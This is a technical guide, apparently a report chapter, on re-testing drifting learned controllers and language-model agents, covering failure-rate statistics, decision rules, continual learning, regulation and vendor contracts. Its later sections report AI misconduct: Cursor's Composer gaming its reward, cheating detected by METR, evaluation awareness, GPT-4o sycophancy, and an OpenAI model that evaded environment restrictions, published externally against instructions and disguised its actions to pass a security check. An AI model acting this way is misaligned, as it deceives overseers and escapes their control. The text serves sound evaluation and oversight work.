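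The cross-entropy method underestimated the pendulum's failure probability by about half because the pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and the method found only one of these failures. All ten attempts gave nearly the same wrong estimate, so repeating the search would not have exposed the mistake. Another method, which used reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances, underestimated both aircraft probabilities by 91% on average. An assessor can guard against such underestimates by starting the search from several very different conditions, and by planting a known fault in the simulator to see whether the search finds it.

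### Correcting simulation with a few real trials

Even a good search only measures how often the controller fails in the simulator. Real trials are slow and may cause harm, but a few of them can correct the results of many simulated ones. This can be done with *prediction-powered inference*, a method that originally combined a few measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning model. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) adapts it to robot arms, using simulator results as the predictions.

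The assessor draws a large set of test conditions at random from those the robot will face. From that set, they pick a few at random and run each one both in reality and in simulation. The rest run only in simulation. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ gⱼ + (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − gᵢ)

where g is 1 if the simulated episode fails and f is 1 if the real one does. The first average covers the N episodes that run only in simulation. The second covers the n paired ones and measures how far the simulator is wrong. A simulator that is too optimistic makes the second average positive, which raises the estimate by the right amount on average.

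The radio operator could use this method during a limited live release of the retrained controller. At ten live episodes a day, it would have 200 after 20 days. It can't run a live episode twice, but it can record the demand in each one and replay it in the simulator. Suppose that 8 of the 200 live episodes fail (4%) and 6 of their simulated copies fail (3%), while 3.5% of 10,000 other simulated episodes fail. The estimated failure rate is 3.5% + (4% − 3%) = 4.5%. This is higher than the live rate because the simulated copies failed less often than the other simulated episodes, which suggests that those 20 days were slightly easier than average.

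How much the simulator helps depends on whether it fails in the same episodes as the real network:

| Failures that occurred in both the live episode and its copy | Standard error | Equivalent number of live episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 points | About 370 |
| None | 1.9 points | About 110 |

Without any simulation, the 200 live episodes have a standard error of about 1.4 points. When the simulator's failures closely match the real ones, it nearly doubles the value of the live trials. When they don't match at all, the operator would have been better off ignoring the simulator. Its overall failure rate was only one point too low in both cases. A simulator that fails half as often as the real network, but only in episodes where the real network also fails, is more useful here than one with the correct failure rate but failures in the wrong episodes.

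At these failure rates, the simulated results help only if their correlation with the real ones is above about 0.44. The operator can keep a weaker correlation from making the estimate worse by multiplying every simulated result by a factor between 0 (which ignores the simulator) and 1, chosen on separate data. With the best factor and unlimited simulation, each live episode gives as much information as 1/(1 − ρ²) live episodes would without the simulator, where ρ is the correlation. That is about two episodes for a correlation of 0.7 and 1.1 for 0.3, so a mediocre simulator saves little live testing.

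These standard errors are rough because there are so few failures, but an approval decision needs a proper bound. MetaFine, a framework for testing robot arms, computes separate intervals for the correction and the simulated average, then adds them. It appears in *Beyond Binary Success: A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation* (2026), which is different from the work by Snyder and colleagues with the same main title. MetaFine gives about 90% of the permitted error to the correction, which is based on far fewer trials. At 95% confidence, that is 4.5% for the correction and 0.5% for the simulated average. In the radio example, even the rough standard error puts the upper bound at about 6.2%, so the retrained controller would not yet pass.

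Paired trials can't confirm an estimate for very rare failures. Even if the simulated and real outcomes agree in all 200 pairs, they could still disagree in up to 1.5% of episodes, which is 75 times the 0.02% estimate for lost emergency calls. Moss and colleagues suggest testing a representative set of the searched conditions that are safe to fly in a real aircraft and comparing the outputs. The radio operator could similarly recreate some of the simulated surges on a few isolated test cells at night, using equipment that imitates a crowd of phones.

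## Deciding whether to restore, restrict, retrain or withdraw

After a re-assessment, the confidence interval for the failure probability may lie entirely below the acceptance limit, lie entirely above it, or include it. The operator tested the retrained controller with a simulator and 200 live episodes and got the third result. The estimated failure rate was 4.5%, with rough bounds of 2.8% and 6.2%, and the limit was 5%.

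An operator with no rule for an inconclusive result will usually leave the system running, because that requires no decision. Before the tests begin, the operator should therefore write down what will happen to the system if the results are inconclusive.

### A decision rule

| Evidence | If the operator can put a failure right | If a failure does lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound within the limit | Restore the policy | Restore it, with the fallback ready to take over |
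| Limit between the two bounds | Let it act in a small share of episodes and test until a fixed date; withdraw it if the result is still inconclusive | Withdraw it and continue testing in simulation or on isolated equipment |
| Lower bound above the limit | Withdraw it from those conditions, then retrain or replace it | Withdraw it from all conditions until the cause is clear |

The operator can put right a few dropped calls, but lost emergency calls cause lasting harm. The operator applies the table separately to each part of the operating domain, so a policy can stay in use under ordinary load but not under heavy load.

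Severity also affects the limit. If lost emergency calls require a limit of 0.01%, a pass takes about 300 days. The evidence stays inconclusive until then, so the policy is out of service for most of a year. This is uncomfortable for an operator that has paid for a controller, but the evidence would not justify restoring it sooner.

Which repair is worth trying depends on the cause. If a sensor was faulty, the operator repairs it and restores the policy once a short run confirms the repair. If the vendor's update raised the failure rate, going back to the approved version may be enough. If conditions changed, the operator has to choose between restricting the policy and retraining it. If nobody can find the cause, the operator can't assume the trouble will stay where it first appeared, so every part of the domain needs new trials.

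Rahman and Tabassum's automatic rule has fewer options. It can do nothing, recalibrate the model's probabilities, retrain the model, or both recalibrate and retrain. The paper assigns these options 0, 1, 5 and 6 points for engineering and governance work, but the points don't cover the harm from bad predictions. The rule also can't take the model out of service. An operator that used this rule for a controller would have to add a withdrawal option and account for harm.

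### Old versions and retrained ones

Restoring the earlier version is attractive because it has already been approved, but that approval covered only the conditions at the time. If heavier load caused the extra failures, restoring that version will not return the failure rate to 2%.

Behdin and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a toy example, the Rusting Pendulum, in which a motor has to swing a rod upright and hold it there while friction in the joint grows over 250,000 steps. They saved a copy of a learning policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. On a pendulum that didn't rust, the later copies did as well as the policy that kept learning. On the rusting one they fell behind, because they had trained on a looser joint and had not learned to push hard enough. An even older copy would have trained on a still looser joint. Rust only gets worse, though,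 whereas the load on the network can return to its old mix once a crowd leaves, and the old version would then suit it again.

Retraining has a less obvious danger. A neural network uses the same weights under all conditions, so training it on heavy-load episodes can also change what it does under ordinary load. Researchers call the loss of old skills *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose that retraining cuts the heavy-load failure rate from 20% to 8% but raises the ordinary-load rate from about 1% to 4%. The overall rate is then

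0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% = 5.2%

A test under heavy load alone would report a great improvement in a controller that is still over the limit.

The retrained policy therefore needs fresh trials at both load levels, and the old controller's 950 ordinary-load episodes don't count towards them. If the operator allows a 2.5% chance of error for each level, three failures in 250 ordinary-load episodes and six in 150 heavy-load ones would put the combined upper bound just under 5%.

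Automatic systems can skip this step. In the design of Ameur and colleagues, the system checks measures of training convergence and then returns the retrained policy to the network without human intervention. Convergence means roughly that further training no longer changes the policy much, so a policy can converge and still make the bad trade described above.

### The end of the example

If the vendor's service returned matching settings when the engineers replayed the stored readings, the policy is probably unchanged, and the heavier load explains most of the extra failures. These are dropped calls and brief interference, which the operator can fix.

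Under heavy load, the approval trials are enough for a decision. Ten failures in 50 episodes give a lower bound of about 11% on the failure rate, more than twice the limit, and nobody selected those trials for their failures. The fallback controller therefore replaces the policy under heavy load. Under ordinary load the policy looks good, with two failures in 140 recent episodes and ten in 950 approval episodes.

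The operator drew that boundary after seeing where the failures fell, which can make the remaining conditions look safer than they are. If the engineers had sorted the 200 flagged episodes into ten groups of 20 by time of day, and the true failure rate had been 7% in every group, about two of the ten groups would have contained no failures by chance, and the operator might have approved the controller for those hours.

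The split by load is much more convincing. If load made no difference, the chance of 12 or more of the 14 failures occurring in the 60 heavy-load episodes would be about one in 80,000. But all those episodes came from two days. The fallback also now runs the busy periods, so ordinary-load episodes will often start from conditions the fallback left. The operator should confirm the restriction with new data.

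It decides in advance to run 250 fresh ordinary-load episodes and to accept at most six failures. Engineers sort the episodes by the demand before each one begins. The arithmetic is as follows:

- A controller with a true failure rate of 5% would have six or fewer failures about 3.1% of the time. Allowing seven would raise this to 6.5%, which is more than the permitted 5%.
- Six failures give an upper bound of 4.7%.
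- A controller that fails 1.05% of the time, as this one did at approval, would pass 98% of the time.

The operator lets the policy act in ten randomly chosen ordinary-load episodes a day for 25 days and gives all the others to the fallback. Using all 70 ordinary-load episodes each day would finish the test in four days, but if episodes from the same day have a correlation of 0.02, those 250 episodes would provide only as much information as about 110 independent ones. Spread over 25 days, they provide as much as about 210, and the policy would still just pass with six failures.

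Suppose that the 25 days produce these results, which are illustrative like all the others:

| Load | Controller | Episodes | Failures | Failure rate | Upper bound at 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Policy | 250 | 4 | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Heavy | Fallback | 750 | 22 | 2.9% | 4.4% |

The policy passes its test, with an upper bound of 3.6% on its failure rate at 95% confidence. The operator also has to check the two controllers together, because customers experience both. With ordinary load in 70% of episodes, together they fail about 2% of the time, with an upper bound of about 4.2%. Allowing for correlation within days raises the bound to 4.5%, which is still within the limit.

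The operator therefore restores the policy under ordinary load and keeps using the fallback under heavy load. The drawback is that the operator bought the policy to carry more traffic than the fallback could, and that extra capacity would be most useful on crowded evenings.

The monitor also needs a new threshold. The old one, 14 failures in 200 episodes, suited a mixture of loads with a 2% failure rate. Ordinary load alone has a failure rate of about 1%, so a threshold of ten failures in 200 gives the same small chance of a false flag. The first few weeks of full service deserve close attention because, unlike in the test, the policy will often start from conditions left by its own earlier actions.

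Several findings would have changed the decision, or still could:

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Seven or more failures in the 250 episodes | The fallback runs everything, and any second attempt has to meet a stricter error allowance |
| The replayed settings don't match | The approval trials describe another policy, so they no longer count as evidence at either load level |
| The fallback fails in more than about 40 of its 750 heavy-load episodes | The arrangement as a whole no longer meets the limit, and the operator needs another controller or more capacity |
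| A retrained policy passes at both load levels | The operator can give heavy load back to it |
| Ordinary-load failures turn out to cut off emergency calls | The operator withdraws the policy, since even 250 clean episodes would only show a failure rate below 1.2% |

### Whether a deployed policy should keep learning

The operator has treated the policy as fixed throughout, but Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should never stop learning if its surroundings are too complex for it to find the best policy and it still receives a reward it can trust. In such a setting, a frozen policy gets worse until somebody notices and retrains it, then starts to get worse again. The radio controller fits their description fairly well, because it still gets a reward at every step and its surroundings now go beyond what its training covered.

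Their two commercial examples are Cursor Tab and Lyft. Cursor Tab, the code-completion tool, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains its reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

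0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is more than 25%. The tool therefore learns to stay silent when it is unsure.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, the new model would make 79 suggestions, of which they would accept about 25 and reject 54, down from 75. Fewer interruptions benefit programmers, but Jain compares the new model with the previous one, not with a copy of the new model that had stopped learning.

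*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft's system estimates, for each place and time, how much an available driver will earn over the next few hours. After each match, the system compares the estimate with what happened and adjusts it. Suppose the estimate for a driver's position is $200, and the driver then takes a $45 trip to a place valued at $175. The total is $220, which is $20 more than expected. With a learning rate of 10%, and ignoring the discount for later earnings, the estimate rises to $202. Every few seconds, the matching program uses the latest estimates to choose among the available pairs of drivers and riders.

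Lyft's switchback experiment on this system ran for a month across the cities it served. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so the time blocks had to be longer than four hours. With the system on, failures to find a driver fell by 13% and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Behdin and colleagues cite an estimate of over $30 million a year in extra revenue, based on Lyft's internal models.

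In Lyft's experiment, the hours with the new system off used matching without reinforcement learning. The experiment is good evidence that the new system beat the old one, but it can't show how much of the gain came from continuing to learn, because a system with fixed estimates would also have accounted for where each trip left the driver. Azagirre and colleagues describe earlier ride-hailing systems that worked this way, with estimates that stayed the same for perhaps a week at a time. Running one of those as a third arm would have tested directly whether continual learning helped.

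Their data offer some indirect support for it. In Miami, the estimated value of a driver rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand grew and drivers were scarce, and came back down a few days later. Fixed estimates from the week before would have missed this change. The comparison covers only the estimates, so it doesn't show how many more riders got a car.

### The case for freezing

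The evidence used to approve a system applies to only one policy, and every update creates a new one. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed policy is easier to test, but argue that it isn't safer because it either degrades or needs people to step in. The radio controller partly supports their argument, since its failure rate more than tripled while its policy stayed the same.

However, their reply doesn't address the speed of testing. Cursor Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in the hour and a half to two hours between updates, which is plenty of evidence about each version. The radio controller completes about eight episodes in two hours. Even if all eight succeeded, the upper bound on its failure probability would be 31%. If the controller were updated as often as Cursor Tab, the operator would never know whether the current version met the limit. A bad code suggestion also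 distracts a programmer only for a moment, so Cursor can release a version to find out whether it is bad.

A policy that learns in service can also learn to exploit faults in its reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two cases from Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The training process originally discarded examples where the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. If uncorrected, this would have sharply reduced how often it edited code. The company noticed through monitoring and changed the reward.

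A learning radio controller could find a similar loophole. If the vendor trained it only on episodes that didn't end in a takeover, the controller could avoid penalties by provoking a takeover whenever things were going badly. The log would show fewer failures, even though engineers would have to take over more often.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such cheating harder to get away with than a simulator does, and that each case works like a bug report. That seems right for faults that users notice quickly, but reports of interference in a neighbouring cell may not reach anyone who knows which controller caused it.

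Behdin and colleagues' advice to treat saved models as evolving, not as separate versions, would make re-assessment much harder. Without versions, nobody could tell which policy a set of trials had tested or restore the one that passed. A system that learns continually can still keep versions. The Oralytics dental trial updated its policy every week and logged the code version behind each decision.

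### Changes approved in advance

An operator who wants neither to freeze a policy nor to let it learn freely can approve a range of changes in advance, along with the test each change must pass. Cursor already does part of this with Composer. It can produce a new version about every five hours, and it evaluates each one for significant regressions before release. Lyft limited what could change by letting its value estimates learn continuously while keeping fixed rules for the program that uses them to pair drivers with riders. Azagirre and colleagues also rejected deep neural networks for the estimates because they considered such networks too opaque for real-time use in such a critical system.

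For the radio controller, the most useful limit would be a fixed filter between the policy and the antennas. If every combination of tilt and power that the filter allows keeps interference below the legal ceiling, no update to the policy can breach that ceiling. The operator has to verify that the filter meets this condition once, and again if the surroundings change. The filter can't ensure that the network carries enough traffic, so each new version of the policy would still need trials for that.

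Those trials limit how often the policy can change. The 234-episode test takes a little over two days, so the operator can update the policy weekly but not hourly. Weekly tests, like repeated attempts after a flag, also have to share one error allowance. To keep the chance of any wrong approval in a year to about 5%, the operator could allow only a 0.1% chance per test, which would lengthen the shortest possible test from 59 clean episodes to 135.

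Behdin and colleagues also want fallback policies and continuous monitoring, so the remaining disagreement is only about who decides when an update goes live. They would prefer the agent to decide. For a controller that runs 100 episodes a day, the argument for leaving that decision with the operator seems stronger, because the agent can produce versions much faster than anyone can test them.

### Legal duties

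The European Union's AI Act allows a form of advance approval for changes to a system. Article 3 defines a *substantial modification* as a change, made after a system goes on the market, that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. The change must also affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

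On a plain reading, heavier load isn't a modification, because nobody has changed the system, but monitoring duties still apply. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to monitor them, and to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. These organisations must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. An operator that may need to compare a flagged window with its approval trials should keep the logs for much longer.

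These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The listed uses include safety components of critical digital infrastructure. An antenna controller that runs the network rather than protecting it may well fall outside that description, so the operator would need legal advice.

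In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration along with the device. According to the agency's guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. The agency favours a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, so a plan to "keep learning" would be too vague. These rules don't bind a radio operator, but such a plan is a good model for an agreement with a vendor.

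Rules like these depend on somebody knowing how to monitor the system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, found many gaps in that knowledge. It drew on three workshops and 87 papers, mostly with generative AI in mind. Workshop participants described a lack of monitoring standards, and some were unsure what to do after a monitor detected an anomaly. They asked for performance baselines and for thresholds of deviation that would trigger a review. According to the report, drift is also hard to detect, and the correct answers needed to check outputs are often late, costly or missing.

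The radio operator is better off than most participants in those workshops because it has a baseline from its approval trials and each episode ends in a pass or a fail. But it has the same difficulty with access. Rao and colleagues report that participants struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and lacked information that other companies held. Their report describes problems but sets no requirements, so an operator that wants better access has to obtain it by contract.

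### Terms for buying a black box

These terms would have saved the operator in the example a good deal of work:

- **Notice of changes.** The vendor announces every change to the model, its serving software or its input processing, and says whether the policy learns in service. The notice period should be longer than the operator's test. The test above took 25 days, so 30 days would be reasonable, with an exception for urgent security repairs.
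- **Control over updates.** The operator can refuse an update or delay it until its own tests are complete, and can have learning switched off.
- **Retained versions.** The vendor keeps the approved version in working order for as long as the operator relies on that approval, and for a fixed period afterwards. A side-by-side comparison under heavy load takes about 15 days, so a version that the vendor deletes within a week of an update is of little use.
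- **Test access.** The operator can query any retained version in a separate session that it can reset. The price should allow for at least a million queries, enough for 10,000 simulated episodes of 100 steps.
- **Records.** Every answer comes with a version identifier. If the policy is random, the answer also includes the probability of the chosen action, or its probability density for continuous settings.
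- **Separate test data.** The vendor does not train on the operator's test readings or use them to choose among candidate models.
- **Help after a flag.** The vendor preserves the current version as soon as the operator reports a flag, and answers questions about recent changes within a stated number of days.

Vendors will resist some of these terms, since storing and serving old models costs money, and a large vendor may refuse to adapt its service for one customer. If the operator can get only one concession, it should probably ask the vendor to keep old versions available for testing. An operator that can query the approved version and the current one on the same readings can detect most unannounced changes by itself. A promise to announce changes would cost the vendor less, but the operator would have no way to check that the vendor had kept it.

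## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A *language-model agent* consists of a language model and software that lets the model use tools, such as a web browser or a file editor. The model writes a request, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. Unlike the radio controller, such an agent may do hundreds of different jobs, in surroundings that nobody can simulate. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning, where the model is the policy and one attempt at a task is an episode.

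Suppose that the network operator also rents an agent that investigates faults and proposes repairs. An engineer might ask it to read a single log or to rewrite the configuration of a whole region. The operator can't simulate everything that engineers might ask, so it approves the agent on a sample of written tasks. The approved profile changes accordingly:

| Part of the profile | Radio controller | Fault-finding agent |
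|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | The mix of ordinary and heavy load | The kinds of task, the share of each, and the agent's tools and permissions |
| Verdict on an episode | Traffic and interference, compared with fixed targets | The decision of a *grader*: a program, a person or another language model that marks the result |
| Behavioural limits | The safety budget | Rules such as "never change live equipment without approval" |
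| Version | The policy | The model, its instructions, its tools and the *harness*, the software that connects them |

The version has to include the harness because a new harness can change the results while the model stays the same. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models with a plain harness and with one that added a memory. The memory didn't improve any model's score on long tasks.

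The mix of tasks matters as much for a language-model agent as load does for the radio controller. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix, so after drift is flagged, the operator should draw new test tasks from recent requests.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can solve a task in the morning and fail it in the afternoon. Researchers use three measures: pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Two invented agents show what an average can hide:

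| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If an agent always fails on the same tasks, the operator can stop using it for those and trust it with the others, but somebody has to check every result if the agent could fail on any task.

Real agents fall in between. Khanal and colleagues cite results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. On the retail tasks, its pass@1 was 61% and its pass^8 was 25%. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so its failures must have been concentrated on some of the tasks.

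In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on each of 191 tasks. They computed twelve measures of the agents' consistency, robustness to disturbances and ability to predict their own failures, and of the harm those failures do. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved only slightly, while success rates rose much faster. Setting the models' randomness to zero, where the provider allowed it, didn't make the results repeatable.

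Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. It equals 1 if every run of a task ends the same way, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. With only five runs, it also flatters unstable agents a little. An agent with an even chance on every task should score 0 but would average about 0.2. An operator who uses this measure needs the success rate beside it.

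Agents can be much less reliable on longer tasks. Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours, and collected 23,392 episodes. On software tasks, the average score, which included credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. If engineers begin to give an agent longer software tasks, its failure rate could therefore rise sharply even if the agent has not been updated.

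The operator has to divide its testing between more tasks and more runs of each task. Milletarì and Kundu show how both affect the variance of the average score:

variance = (B + W/N) / M

Here M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs of each, B is the variance between tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, measured B as 0.143 and W as 0.040 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 professional tasks. These values give the following standard errors, in points out of 100:

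| Design | Runs | Error in the score on these tasks | Error in the score on all tasks of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 tasks, once each | 87 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 87 tasks, five times each | 435 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 435 tasks, once each | 435 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The operator can check whether the agent has changed since approval by rerunning the old tasks several times and comparing the scores. Estimating how often the agent fails in service mostly requires more tasks. The right balance between repeated runs and more tasks depends on how much the agent's scores vary between runs of the same task. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which covers 2,160 runs on each of four tasks, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration.

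Repeated runs are most useful on tasks whose results vary between runs. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 agents that operate robots, ran each of the 23 most variable tasks four times and each of the other 19 once. Those 111 episodes gave a steadier overall score than three runs of every task, which would have taken 126. After drift, however, a previously steady task may be the one that changed, so the operator shouldn't rely entirely on the old ranking of tasks by variability.

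Measurements of stability can also vary from one set of runs to the next. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of the 87 tasks and found that the verdict varied on 25% of them. When they repeated this on a random 50 of those tasks under the same configuration, the verdict varied on 46%. They treat the stability result as an estimate from a sample, which more runs would make more precise. An unannounced change to the hosted model could also have contributed to the difference, and a change detector like the one Chauvin and colleagues built could help rule that out.

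### How grading decides the result

Errors in the grader can look like drift or hide it. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Success rates were significantly higher on the remaining 26. An operator that approved an agent on all 50 tasks and re-tested it on the 26 would see a higher success rate even if the agent had not changed.

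The operator can mark the saved work from the approval trials again with the new grader, as with a changed counting rule for the radio controller. If the grader is a hosted language model, its provider may change it without notice, so the operator should also keep a set of outputs with known verdicts and have the grader mark them before each re-test.

Sediqin and colleagues re-marked the saved work of five agents with the benchmark's own graders. For each agent, between two and nine recorded passes became failures, and one or two recorded failures became passes. The researchers also checked whether the agent had worked out its answer, whether its final report was true, and whether five runs gave the same verdict. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, 76 of 180 did, and the most common reason for rejection was that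 the verdict varied between runs. Language models labelled some of the evidence, but the two checks that didn't use these labels accounted for most of the rejections on both benchmarks. An answer with no visible working doesn't prove that the agent meant to cheat.

METR's (2026) independent assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can change a result. METR tried to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

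| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given; the estimate is far beyond the reliable range |

Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which partly explains why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

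The time horizon measures capability, not failure rate. A horizon of 11.3 hours means that the model fails about half the time on tasks of that length, but an operator can't use it to work out how often the model fails on the ten-minute tasks their engineers send.

How the operator counts detected cheats affects the failure rate. Suppose that 100 attempts include 50 honest successes, 20 detected cheats and 30 ordinary failures. The failure rate is 50% if cheats count as failures, 37.5% if they are left out and 30% if they count as successes. Counting them as failures makes sense if the approved profile includes behavioural limits. Undetected cheats still count as successes, so a better detector would raise the measured failure rate even if the agent hadn't changed. The operator should therefore re-mark the old records with the better detector.

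### Leaked and recognised tests

An agent may have trained on the test tasks before it is re-tested, either because somebody published them or because the vendor trains on customers' requests. If an agent solves 70% of new tasks, but 20 of the operator's 100 test tasks have leaked and it now solves all of those, it would score about 76%. The operator could look for a leak by comparing the agent's scores on old tasks and new ones of the same type, but would need about 440 of each for a six-point gap to reach two standard errors. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate new variants, for instance by renaming fields or reordering a database's replies.

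A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it infers that it is being watched, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

It is unclear how much evaluation awareness matters in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models and found that they could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in every model. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises earlier work in which awareness had little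 effect on behaviour. One study compared how often models comply when they believe they are observed and when they don't, and found a gap above 1% in only five of 25 models.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, attributes a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested mainly to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and much less to the model's size. A vendor's update could therefore make an agent better at recognising the operator's tests, in which case its results from before and after the update would no longer be comparable.

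The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the developer's model mentioned being in a test during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in the tests that tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. This is only a partial check because, as the report acknowledges, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. As with the replay of stored readings, the operator should make its tests look like normal work.

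### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because the updated model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy.

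Before the launch, the offline tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the users' positive response and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a trial that measures approval, just as a radio controller will do well on its vendor's own reward. Someone who receives flattering advice may also never find out that it was bad, whereas a programmer soon notices a bad suggestion from Cursor Tab.

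The withdrawal was quick:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update in stages |
| 27 April | OpenAI concludes from early use and feedback that the behaviour is unacceptable, and changes the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |

Returning to the earlier version made sense because the update had caused the problem and the model's surroundings had hardly changed in four days. But OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so the earlier version hadn't passed one either. OpenAI's two statements give no rate of sycophantic answers for either version, so outsiders can't judge how large the drift was. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the model kept the name GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether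 their findings still applied.

OpenAI then changed its approval process. It said that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if user trials looked good and the problem could not be measured precisely. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. An assessor cannot calculate the error rate of a human veto, but reviewers who hold one can block a model for a failure that no test covers.

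### The pause of a long-running model

The second case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model repeatedly got around the restrictions on its working environment. In one incident it published a result outside the company against its instructions, and in another it disguised what it was doing to get past a security check. The existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. Some safeguards checked each action separately, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that led to an unacceptable result.

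OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model further, partly to help it remember instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and published some of its reasons:

| Question | What OpenAI reported | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
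| Do the new safeguards work? | In replays of "a small set" of earlier situations, they caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were of low severity | The number of replays, the share of actions caught and the rate of false alarms |
| Does the model behave better? | Improvement on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in use | Scores before and after the changes |
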